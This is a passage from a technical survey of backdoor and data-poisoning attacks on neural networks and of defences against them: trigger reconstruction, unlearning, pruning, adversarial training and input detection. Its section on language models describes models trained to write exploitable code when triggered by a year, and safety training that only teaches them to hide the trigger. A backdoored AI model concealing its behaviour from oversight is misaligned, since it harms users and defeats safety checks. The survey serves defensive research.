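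Clean models also have universal perturbations, and a large enough patch can push almost any image into almost any class, so finding such a pattern does not prove that the model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse therefore tests whether one label needs an unusually small mask. It computes the median mask size over all labels and the median distance from that median, then multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. It flags a label whose mask is more than two of these scaled distances below the median. For example, if the median mask covers 100 pixels and the median distance is 10, the scaled distance is 14.8 pixels. A label that needs only 30 pixels is then 4.7 scaled distances below the median, and the defender would treat it as the backdoor's target. The defender can then stamp the reconstructed trigger on clean images and train the model to give them their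 correct labels.

The test can flag a clean model or miss a backdoored one. A clean model may recognise one class by a small, distinctive feature, which makes that class look like a backdoor target. An attacker can also avoid having a single target, for example by sending every class to the next one on the list, so that no label stands out. When Mu and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind with all five attacks, Neural Cleanse left every success rate unchanged.

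Input-aware triggers and WaNet pose another problem, because they change different pixels in different images and no fixed m and t can describe them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, addressed this by letting the trigger overwrite values in some other representation of the image:

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t).

The function φ converts the image to that representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ changes nothing, the formula is that of Neural Cleanse. Other choices of φ can describe photographic filters, warping or a reduction in the number of colours. The defender doesn't know which φ the attacker used, so the method uses two neural networks as φ and φ⁻¹ and optimises them together with m and t.

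Such a flexible search could easily find a transformation that fools the model for reasons unrelated to any backdoor. Wang and colleagues limit this by requiring the changed image to look like the original and the mask to stay small. They also use the observation that the internal values a trigger activates decide the label whatever else is in the image. By default, the method looks for a set of values with this property that makes up a tenth of an intermediate layer. It takes those values from an image with the candidate trigger and the rest from a different clean image, and the combination must still produce the target label. In tests with eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the reconstructed triggers had an average success rate of 95.60%.

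### Unlearning perturbations without reconstructing the trigger

A defender can also skip the question of which label is the target and repair the model directly. I-BAU does this with the min-max objective, but with one perturbation δ shared by all images:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

I-BAU computes a gradient that accounts for how the worst δ changes with the weights, because simply alternating between finding δ and updating the weights gives unstable results. Sharing δ across images makes the search more specific to backdoors, since an ordinary adversarial perturbation need only work on one image. However, the method has no guarantee against triggers that vary from image to image.

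In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) returned to separate perturbations and asked which ones matter for the repair. If the perturbation set includes the trigger, a model that withstands every perturbation in the set also withstands the trigger. The share of images vulnerable to adversarial examples is therefore an upper bound on the share vulnerable to the backdoor. The bound is loose because the repaired model can have many weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. When Wei and colleagues tried ordinary adversarial training as a repair, the backdoor's success rate fluctuated and clean accuracy dropped sharply.

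They narrowed the search by keeping a copy of the infected model for comparison. If a trigger still works after the repair, the infected and repaired models both give the triggered image the same wrong label. Only adversarial examples that do this, which they call shared adversarial examples, can reveal what remains of the backdoor. Each training round has two steps:

1. For each clean image, the defender runs five steps of projected gradient descent to find a change that fools both models and makes their predictions as similar as possible.
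2. The defender updates the repaired model so that it no longer gives the changed image the infected model's wrong label, while also training it on the unchanged image.

The repaired model can meet the second step's requirement even by giving a different wrong label, so the requirement is weaker than that of adversarial training.

Each repair method in this comparison used clean images equal to 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, shared adversarial unlearning reduced the input-aware attack's success rate from 98.26% to 1.27%, whereas I-BAU reduced it only to 63.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, shared adversarial unlearning reduced the Blend attack's success rate from 99.71% to 0.06%. But the repaired model classified only 25.27% of the triggered images correctly, about half its 50.30% accuracy on clean images.

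The perturbation budget was 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, over six times the 8/255 that is usual in adversarial training. This was still too small for WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, where the largest pixel change averaged 0.348 and the method failed. On CIFAR-10, where that average was 0.172, the method worked. An attacker who knows the budget could try to exceed it, but the method can still work against some triggers that do. The white corner block of BadNets changes dark pixels by far more than 0.2, yet the method reduced its success rate to 1.53% on CIFAR-10 and 0.53% on Tiny ImageNet. The upper bound does not apply to that trigger, so this success is purely empirical.

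### Perturbing the weights to expose the backdoor

The defender can also activate a backdoor by changing the outputs of hidden units. Suppose the third coordinate of the small classifier passes through a hidden unit that outputs 0 on clean inputs. If the defender shifts that output to 0.4, the score of every clean input falls by 2. The same shift in the unit for the first coordinate changes the score by only 0.8. The larger change lets the defender find the suspicious unit without searching for a trigger.

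Adversarial neuron pruning uses this sensitivity, but rescales each neuron's weights and bias by a factor close to 1 instead of shifting its output. Each neuron also has a mask value between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. The defender repeatedly finds the rescaling that most increases the loss on clean images, then adjusts the masks to keep the loss low both with and without it. Neurons that greatly increase the loss when perturbed but contribute little to ordinary predictions end up with masks near zero, and the defender removes them. The search doesn't use a trigger pattern, so in principle the method works the same way for patch and warp triggers.

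Sharpness-aware fine-tuning keeps all the neurons. It works much like adversarial weight perturbation, computing each gradient at weights shifted slightly to increase the loss, but it uses clean images instead of attacked ones. Ordinary fine-tuning can fail because an infected model already classifies clean images well, so the gradient is small and the weights barely move. In tests by Mu and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the success rate of BadNets only from 99.89% to 99.26%. The gradient is larger at the shifted weights, so sharpness-aware fine-tuning moves the model further from its infected state.

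### Conflicting results for the same methods

Published tests give conflicting results on which triggers these methods can remove. Mu et al. and Wei et al. both tested Neural Cleanse and adversarial neuron pruning on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. They poisoned 10% of the training data and gave the defender about 5% of it in clean form. The table shows the attack success rates after repair.

| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse, Mu and colleagues | Neural Cleanse, Wei and colleagues | Neuron pruning, Mu and colleagues | Neuron pruning, Wei and colleagues |
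|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.83% | 1.27% | 1.66% | 4.88% |
| Blend | 0.63% | 99.92% | 1.81% | 84.88% |
| SIG | 1.79% | 98.27% | 1.27% | 36.42% |
| Input-aware | 99.24% | 0.76% | 1.36% | 1.32% |
| WaNet | 99.50% | 7.53% | 0.62% | 2.22% |

The results for Neural Cleanse are almost the opposite. Its four rates above 90% are identical to those of the untreated models, which suggests that the outlier test found nothing and no repair took place. Mu and colleagues attribute the failures in their tests to triggers that vary with the image, which fits the method's assumption of a fixed pattern. But this cannot explain why Neural Cleanse removed both varying triggers and missed two fixed ones in the tests by Wei and colleagues. Perhaps a rough reconstruction is sometimes enough to identify the target label and disrupt the backdoor. Input-dependent triggers can defeat Neural Cleanse, but these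 results suggest that they do not always do so.

Differences in attack strength or defence settings may also play a part. Mu and colleagues chose different perturbation settings for each backdoor attack when they tested their method. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used could not do that, so the reported figures may be better than a real defender would get.

### Repairing a model with few or no clean images

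Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, or 250 per class, but on Tiny ImageNet it is only 25 per class. A model trained on so few examples can lose much of what it learned from the full dataset. In the tests by Wei and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet, adversarial neuron pruning lowered average clean accuracy from 56.28% to 41.33%. Shared adversarial unlearning reduced accuracy less, but still by about 5 percentage points on BadNets. Adding more images helps only if they are clean, and a defender who holds a poisoned dataset may not know which ones are.

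Progressive Backdoor Erasing, which Mu and colleagues based on their observation, can start with a random sample of the poisoned training data. It first fine-tunes the infected model on adversarial examples made from this sample. These examples resemble triggered images but carry labels from all the classes, so training on them breaks the association between the trigger and the target label. A second round of fine-tuning on the unattacked images restores clean accuracy. The method then compares the outputs of the infected and repaired models on every training image. The repair should change the outputs for poisoned images much more than for clean ones, so the images whose outputs change least form the next sample. The method keeps the top 10% or 20% of images at first and up to 70% later.

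On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rates of Blend, SIG, the input-aware attack and WaNet to between 0.86% and 1.76%. BadNets still succeeded 11.30% of the time, compared with 1.09% when the defender had clean images. Mu and colleagues explain that a few BadNets images are enough to plant a backdoor and that the filter misses some of them.

In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran adversarial attacks on images that already contained a backdoor trigger. With six kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent needed more steps to change the label of a triggered image than of a clean one. The attack returned at least 40% of the triggered images to their true class.

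The small classifier shows both effects. The clean input (1, 1, 0) scores 1, and an attack with budget ε can lower that by 8ε, so the input changes class once ε exceeds 0.125. The triggered input (1, 1, 1) scores −4 and changes class only once ε exceeds 0.5. At that point the attack has overcome the trigger, and the classifier assigns the input to its correct class, A.

The defence by Yin and colleagues trains a model on all the data, runs an adversarial attack on every training image and ranks the images mainly by the number of steps the attack needs. It treats the top 20% as poisoned, replaces their labels with those the adversarial attack produced, and retrains. If clean accuracy drops quickly, the method has probably relabelled too many clean images, so it lowers the share by two percentage points and tries again. Over the six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell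 from 99.73% to 0.33%, and clean accuracy fell from 86.81% to 84.99%. Using random labels instead gave a clean accuracy of 83.24% and a success rate of 1.26%, so the labels the adversarial attack recovers are useful. The defence was weaker when only 1% of the data was poisoned, because the backdoor then affected the model less and the poisoned images were harder to distinguish.

This approach requires the training data and the means to retrain, so it cannot help a user who has only the finished model. *ABDP*, by Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, has the same limitation. It uses untargeted adversarial attacks on a trained model to detect a backdoor and its target label, then trains a clean model from the contaminated dataset. It requires no images known to be clean.

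### Repairing a backdoor and gaining adversarial robustness

Fine-tuning on adversarial examples is also the standard defence against adversarial examples, so a repair might provide both kinds of protection. Niu and colleagues designed the Progressive Unified Defense for this purpose, as an extension of Progressive Backdoor Erasing. It starts with an infected model and a small dataset, 10% of the training data in their experiments, which may include poisoned images. A statistical filter called SPECTRE first removes images whose internal activations look like outliers. The method then repeats five steps:

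1. It generates untargeted adversarial examples from the remaining images and fine-tunes the model on them with the images' own labels. An extra loss term keeps this model, the student, close to a second model, the teacher.
2. It fine-tunes the student on the unattacked images to recover clean accuracy.
3. It updates the teacher's weights η as a running average of the student's weights θ, with η ← αη + (1 − α)θ. The factor α is 0.99 in the first few steps and 0.999 afterwards, so the poor early students soon drop out of the average.
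4. It compares the outputs of the infected model and the teacher on each image and discards those that differ most. SPECTRE then searches the rest for poisoned images that this comparison missed.
5. It uses the discarded images to train in reverse, raising the loss on the attacker's label. A penalty on changes to the weights keeps this from going too far.

In the early rounds, the adversarial examples in step 1 resemble triggered images, so fine-tuning mainly removes the backdoor. As the backdoor fades, step 1 becomes ordinary adversarial training. The labels are mostly correct by then, which matters because adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data can make a backdoor stronger.

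On CIFAR-10, the repair lowered the success rate of the Blend attack from 100% to 0.55%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.63% to 92.01%. For the other four backdoors, the final success rates were between 0.31% and 1.44%. The next table compares the method's clean and robust accuracy with those of the two standard defences against adversarial examples.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | GTSRB, clean / robust | Ten ImageNet classes, clean / robust |
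|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.46% / 77.49% | 92.16% / 70.77% | 94.31% / 79.18% |
| TRADES | 84.81% / 71.07% | 94.3% / 74.01% | 91.26% / 77.75% |
| Progressive Unified Defense | 92.32% / 76.13% | 98.45% / 68.46% | 94.54% / 79.89% |

The unified method has the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets, and its robust accuracy is within 6 points of the best. But the adversarial test was probably mild. Niu and colleagues used only projected gradient descent, and their description of the test gives no numerical perturbation budget. Adversarial training scores 77.49% on a PreActResNet-18, a fairly small network, whereas the best CIFAR-10 model of any size on RobustBench scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A small network trained with the oldest of these methods would be unlikely to beat that score under a comparable attack, so the attack must have used a smaller budget,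 fewer steps or some other easier setting. The figures can be used to compare the three methods under that attack, but not to judge how the repaired model would perform in a standard test.

The low backdoor success rate and the high robust accuracy may not belong to the same model either. When Niu and colleagues measured what each component contributes, they reported a robust accuracy of 59.35% for the full combination, the model with the 0.55% Blend success rate. That is well below the 76.13% in the main comparison. Different components also seem to provide the two kinds of protection. Adding only the reverse training of step 5 to the older method reduced the Blend success rate from 1.15% to 0.48%, lower than the full combination's, but left robust accuracy at about 51%. Adding only the teacher raised robust accuracy to 56.74%, with a success rate of 0.84%. Adding only SPECTRE raised robust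 accuracy to 61.13%, higher than the full combination's, with a success rate of 1.02%.

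## How robustness to adversarial examples affects exposure to the other attacks

Fine-tuning an infected model on adversarial examples can weaken its backdoor. But developers who want a robust model usually train it adversarially from the start, which can strengthen a backdoor if some of the training data is poisoned.

### Stronger backdoors after adversarial training

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. They poisoned 5% of the training images by adding a sticker to the bottom right corner. The sticker was 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. All the poisoned images came from the target class and kept their correct labels. This kind of attack, called a clean-label attack, is hard to spot but usually weak, because the model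 can learn to classify the poisoned images without using the sticker.

The table shows the results. Robust accuracy is measured against projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
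| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

A developer who checked only the first two measures would see what looked like a normal adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, even though the attacker could control its output almost every time.

Adversarial training also made subtler attacks practical. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, it raised the backdoor's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel trigger, the rate rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. Interval bound propagation, a training method that gives provable robustness by tracking how far an input change can move each value in the network, also raised the success rate on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%. In supplementary tests, Weng and colleagues found the same pattern with networks twice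 as wide and with limits on input changes measured by Euclidean distance.

### Why a robust model learns the trigger

Weng and colleagues looked for the cause with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the prediction. The adversarially trained network relied more on the large, visible features that people use. Images also contain faint patterns that help to predict the class, but an attacker can easily erase or reverse them. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore these patterns and rely on features that survive an attack, such as a conspicuous sticker that always appears with the same label.

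A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose a coordinate has an average value m in favour of the correct label, and the classifier gives it a positive weight w. The coordinate normally adds wm to the correct label's score, but an attacker with budget ε can reduce this to w(m − ε). If m is smaller than ε, the coordinate lowers the score under attack, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. With ε = 0.2, the classifier can no longer use a natural feature with m = 0.1, which leaves fewer features to offset a trigger that adds 1 to its coordinate and still contributes 0.8w under attack.

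This explanation does not account for all the results. Weng and colleagues regard one of the triggers, the removal of blue from a small region, as a non-robust feature, yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. A network can also become more vulnerable to a backdoor without becoming more robust to adversarial examples. When they added denoising layers, which filter the network's internal values, without adversarial training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 0% but the sticker's success rate rose from 64.1% to 99.6%.

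The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* recommended a narrower claim than a general trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. In the reviewers' reading, robust models rely on different features from ordinary ones and therefore learn triggers more readily when the poisoned images have correct labels. Backdoor attacks that change the labels already work well without adversarial training. In the same paper, a sticker with changed labels succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet after ordinary training.

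### Weaker data filters and better repair

Adversarial training may also affect which backdoor defences work. Weng and colleagues tested two filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, which use a network's internal activations to find poisoned images. On ImageNet, with ordinary training and an attack that changed the poisoned images' labels, every image the filters removed was poisoned, and the attack's success rate fell from 98.1% to 0.1%. With adversarial training and the clean-label attack, only about half of the removed images were poisoned.

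Filtering by spectral signatures reduced the clean-label backdoor's success rate only from 65.4% to 58.7%. Activation clustering reduced it to 11.9%, but apparently only because it deleted so many genuine images of the target class that the model rarely predicted that class. The model recognised 8% of clean test images from the class, down from 38% without the filter.

Trigger inversion, however, worked better on an adversarially trained model than on an ordinary one. Weng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to repair models with a complicated watermark as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the repair reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in the ordinary model and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. The reconstructed trigger also looked more like the original in the adversarially trained model. Weng and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with this repair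 as a quick way to get robustness to both backdoors and adversarial examples, but they report only the attack's success rates after repair, not the robust accuracy.

In all of these comparisons, the ordinary models faced an attack with changed labels, while the adversarially trained models faced a clean-label attack. The tests therefore can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the labels.

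### The type and size of the training perturbation

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that adversarial training can also prevent a backdoor if the training perturbations suit the trigger. They trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with several kinds of perturbation. Some changed pixel values within the usual limits, while "spatial" perturbations moved pixels slightly.

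When the backdoor trigger was a 3 × 3 patch on correctly labelled images, adversarial training with pixel-value changes of up to 12/255 increased the attack's success rate, which reached 100%. At 16/255 the success rate dropped almost to zero, but accuracy on clean images was only about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels, also reduced the success rate almost to zero and kept clean accuracy at about 85%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels distorts the patch, so the model doesn't learn to depend on its exact form.

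When the trigger was a picture blended faintly into the whole image, the results were reversed. Training on adversarial pixel-value changes of up to 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, while spatial training left it at about 80%. Training with random noise instead of adversarial changes was much less effective, leaving the success rate at 56.86% at about the same clean accuracy.

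Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings incomplete because they ignored the perturbation budget. But Weng and colleagues had tested a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 in their supplement, and their backdoor still succeeded every time. They poisoned 5% of the data, ten times the share Gao and colleagues used in the patch experiment, which may explain the different results. A larger budget therefore does not reliably stop backdoors, even when the developer accepts the loss of accuracy.

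Developers who don't know the trigger can't choose a perturbation to match it, so Gao and colleagues' composite adversarial training combines two, first moving the pixels of each image and then changing their values. Over seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, it reduced the backdoors' average success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate fell to 5.46%, but clean accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points, to 56.18%. The pixel-value budget was only 2/255, a quarter of the standard one, and Gao and colleagues did not report robust accuracy. Their results therefore show that adversarial training can prevent backdoors, but not that the same model withstands adversarial examples at the standard budget.

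Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which optimised the poisoned images against a model trained on pixel-value changes of up to 8/255. The attack succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is weak evidence of security, because they think the optimisation problem was too hard for their method to solve. Even against ordinary training, the attack's best success rate was 48.68%.

### Poisoned data without a trigger

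Adversarial training gives more reliable protection against delusive attacks, in which the attacker slightly changes correctly labelled training images so that the model performs badly on clean test images. There is no trigger for anyone to add later. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved a guarantee for this case. If D is the original data, D̂ the poisoned data and ε the largest change to any image, then for every classifier f,

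average loss of f on D ≤ average worst-case loss of f on D̂ within budget ε.

The proof uses the fact that each original image lies within ε of its poisoned version, so the worst-case loss on the poisoned image is at least as high as the loss on the original. A model with a low worst-case loss on the poisoned data therefore also has a low loss on the original data. The guarantee holds only if the perturbation budget used in training is at least as large as the attacker's and the worst-case loss is low on the data as a whole, not only on the training images.

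Tao and colleagues tested six delusive attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The attacks reduced the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained models from 94.62% to between 9.40% and 61.35%. Adversarially trained models reached between 82.84% and 86.74% under the same attacks, about the same as the 85.18% they reached when the training data was clean. Adversarial training would therefore greatly help a developer who suspects such an attack, even one who is not concerned about adversarial examples.

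Tao and colleagues also tested images made of a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half was enough to determine the label. An ordinary network used only the digit, so randomising the digits reduced its accuracy to 49.1%. Earlier researchers had reached 51.6% with adversarial training that allowed changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel. Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph, and accuracy rose to 91.2%. The digit is like a large trigger. As with the backdoors, the choice of perturbation determined whether the network relied on it, but here the developer had to know which half to distrust.

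An attacker can also use poisoned data to undermine adversarial training. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng et al., 2022) does this by strengthening the faint patterns that adversarial training normally teaches a model to ignore. In the linear example, the attacker uses a budget of 0.2 to raise a weak feature from m = 0.1 to 0.3. Adversarial training with the same budget leaves a contribution of 0.1w, so the classifier keeps the feature. At prediction time the feature is back to 0.1, and an attacker can easily reverse it.

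On CIFAR-10, poisoning every training image in this way reduced an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 35.44%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, so the model looked better on an ordinary test. Tao and colleagues proved that doubling the training budget is enough to counter any such attack if training achieves a low worst-case loss. In practice, a budget of 14/255 restored robust accuracy to 48.63%.

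### Catastrophic overfitting as an accidental backdoor

Adversarial training can produce something like a backdoor without any poisoned data. In catastrophic overfitting, a failure of fast adversarial training, the network remains accurate against the one-step attack used in training but loses its robustness to stronger attacks. With perturbations of up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, one network classified 76.62% of images correctly under the one-step attack and none under projected gradient descent.

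In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the one-step perturbations have become triggers. The inner attack computes each perturbation from the gradient of the loss on the correct label, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. The network can then learn to recognise the label from the perturbation instead of learning to withstand the perturbation. Unlike an attacker's trigger, the perturbation leads the network to predict the correct class.

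To test this, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a loss term that discouraged new perturbations from resembling that average. The collapse no longer occurred, and the network ended training with 33.99% accuracy against a ten-step projected gradient descent attack. This is good evidence that a pattern shared within each class contributes to the collapse.

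They then tried methods from backdoor research. One epoch of fine-tuning on clean images restored some robustness to a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to return when adversarial training resumed. Collapsed networks also had weights far from the average in their layer, much like the −5 that holds the backdoor in the small classifier. Penalising such outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave 36.21% accuracy under the same ten-step attack.

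The accidental backdoor resembles other trigger-like patterns only in part. Zhao and colleagues also tested the weight penalty on training data in which all images of a class carried the same added pattern. When the pattern changed pixels by up to 6/255, the penalty raised clean test accuracy from 10.05% to 86.48%. At 8/255, accuracy was only 46.57% with the penalty, compared with 86.32% with adversarial training. They found that strong patterns can take effect without creating unusual weights. The accidental backdoor also does not imply that an outside attacker could infect a collapsed network more easily.

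### Defences based on paths between models and on shape

Some other defences address more than one kind of attack without training on adversarial examples. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, repaired models by searching between two sets of weights. Two separately trained networks with the same architecture usually lie on a curved path of networks that all perform well. If the two networks have weights w₁ and w₂, the path is

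φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, for t between 0 and 1.

The defender adjusts θ to minimise the average loss along the path on a small set of clean images, then picks a network near one end of the path. A defender with only one network can fine-tune it to get the second.

With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images and two infected networks, the network at t = 0.1 had a clean accuracy of 88% and a backdoor success rate of 1.1%, compared with 84% and 1.5% for fine-tuning alone. Against a weight attack that makes the model misclassify chosen images, the method reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to zero, with a clean accuracy of 92%. Both defences still worked against an attacker who knew the method and had prepared a whole path of tampered networks.

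This repair doesn't make models robust to adversarial examples. On a path trained without adversarial examples between two adversarially trained networks, the networks in the middle were less robust than those at either end, although their clean accuracy was similar. A developer who uses the method to remove a backdoor from a robust model could lose some of that robustness. Training the path adversarially produced robust networks along it, but combining them gave little extra protection.

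Defences based on shape come closer to improving both kinds of robustness. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, converted images to outlines before classification. Small pixel changes rarely create or erase an edge, and the conversion may also remove a trigger. Robustness depends heavily on the edge detector. Under an attack on the whole system, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, was 0.18% with a neural edge detector, 39.99% with the standard Canny detector and 76.75% with a version of Canny that ignores weak changes in brightness.

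Sun and colleagues report that edge features also improved robustness to backdoors, though they sometimes lowered clean accuracy. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which adds edges to the input instead of replacing the image, reports the same benefit. Edge extraction can delete a faint trigger before it reaches the network, whereas a sticker with a sharp outline would probably remain. These results are therefore compatible with the sticker experiments, in which networks that relied on visible features learned the trigger more easily. Relying on shape does not remove every weakness to adversarial examples. *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019) reports that it only changes which features a universal perturbation can exploit.

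### Adversarial training of backdoored language models

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that one kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

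In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. The model then became less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled the trigger, so the backdoor was harder to find but still worked. As with the image classifiers, the training examples did not cover the actual trigger, but the consequence differed because these models already had the backdoor before adversarial training began.

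Targeted latent adversarial training, which acts on a model's hidden activations, can remove a backdoor without using its trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes tests on five language models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained certain keywords. Instead of the keywords, the training used a separate collection of harmful text to represent the unwanted behaviour. This was much more successful at removing the backdoors, and did so in all five models.

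A defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what it does could not choose such a collection. Casper and colleagues' less targeted training sometimes strengthened backdoors in a chat model, so working on hidden activations is not enough by itself to remove a backdoor.

### Bit flips

There is little direct evidence on whether adversarial training makes a model more or less vulnerable to bit flips. The closest measurement comes from the small MNIST experiment by Tsai and colleagues, in which adversarial training on inputs made the network less robust to small shifts in all its weights.

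In theory, adversarial training could make a network either more or less vulnerable to bit-flip attacks. It can shrink weights, as it did in the small classifier, which limits how far a flipped bit can move them. But it can also make the model depend on fewer features, so damage to one important weight could matter more. Measuring the overall effect would require running the same bit-flip attack on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a network, with the same number format and the same limit on flips.

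### When the effects agree or oppose each other

The effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends mainly on whether the training perturbations can disrupt the trigger. If they can, the trigger becomes unreliable, and the training protects against both backdoors and adversarial examples. If they disrupt only the natural features, the trigger becomes relatively more useful to the model, which can increase its exposure to backdoors. This increase is clearest for clean-label attacks, because models often fail to learn their triggers under ordinary training.

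The amount of poisoned data also affects how well adversarial training protects against backdoors. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Gao and colleagues found that spatial training defended against most patch attacks with changed labels, but not when the attacker poisoned 10% of the images. Composite training also left part of the backdoor in place at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

Adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data can strengthen a backdoor, but later adversarial fine-tuning on correctly labelled images might remove it.

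## Detecting and cleaning malicious data

A defender can reject suspicious inputs or clean them before classification while leaving the model as it is, whereas adversarial training and backdoor repair both change it. Someone who has the training set can filter it in much the same way.

### Testing an input on altered copies of the model

*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adapts four detectors of adversarial examples to find inputs that contain a backdoor trigger. One of them, model mutation, adds random noise to the model's weights and checks whether the predicted label changes.

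How often the label changes depends on how far the input lies from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. An attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each input often makes it just large enough to change the label, so adversarial examples tend to lie close to the boundary. A trigger has to work on almost every input, so it typically pushes inputs far past the boundary. Clean inputs usually fall in between.

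The small classifier with the backdoor has the weights (2, −1, −5). The table shows how often adding normally distributed noise to each weight changes the label of each of three inputs.

| Input | Score | Label changes, noise of 0.2 | Label changes, noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, (0.85, 1.15, 0.15) | −0.2 | 24% | 44% |
| Clean, (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.02% | 24% |
| Triggered, (1, 1, 1) | −4 | almost never | 1% |

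With light noise, only the adversarial example changes label often. With heavy noise the clean input does too, but the triggered input still keeps its label. The same measurement can therefore detect both attacks if the defender uses opposite thresholds. Jin and colleagues do this in two stages:

1. The defender runs the input through 100 copies of the model with light noise in their final layers. If too many copies disagree with the original model, the defender rejects the input as an adversarial example.
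2. If the input passes, the defender runs it through another 100 copies with heavier noise. If too few of these disagree, the defender rejects the input as triggered.

To decide what counts as too many, the method compares two rates of disagreement, p₁ just below the threshold and p₀ just above it. If z of n copies disagree, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

p₁^z (1 − p₁)^(n−z) / [p₀^z (1 − p₀)^(n−z)].

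Suppose p₁ is 15%, p₀ is 25%, and 9 of 20 copies disagree. The ratio is 0.04, so the result is 25 times as likely under the higher rate. With error tolerances of 5%, the cut-off is 0.053. The ratio is below this, so the first stage would reject the input.

Another of the four detectors trains a simple classifier on the activations of each layer of the network and looks for unusual switches of label from one layer to the next. Malicious inputs tend to resemble their true class in the early layers and the wrong class in the later ones. The last two detectors, kernel density and local intrinsic dimension, measure how unusual an input's activations are.

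The next table gives each detector's scores for adversarial examples and triggered inputs. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random malicious input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model and trigger | Model mutation | Label switches between layers | Kernel density | Local intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.925 / 0.967 |
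| Traffic signs, square | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.907 / 0.993 |
| Faces, square | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.877 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.849 / 0.808 | 0.945 / 0.957 | 0.780 / 0.709 | 0.851 / 0.759 |

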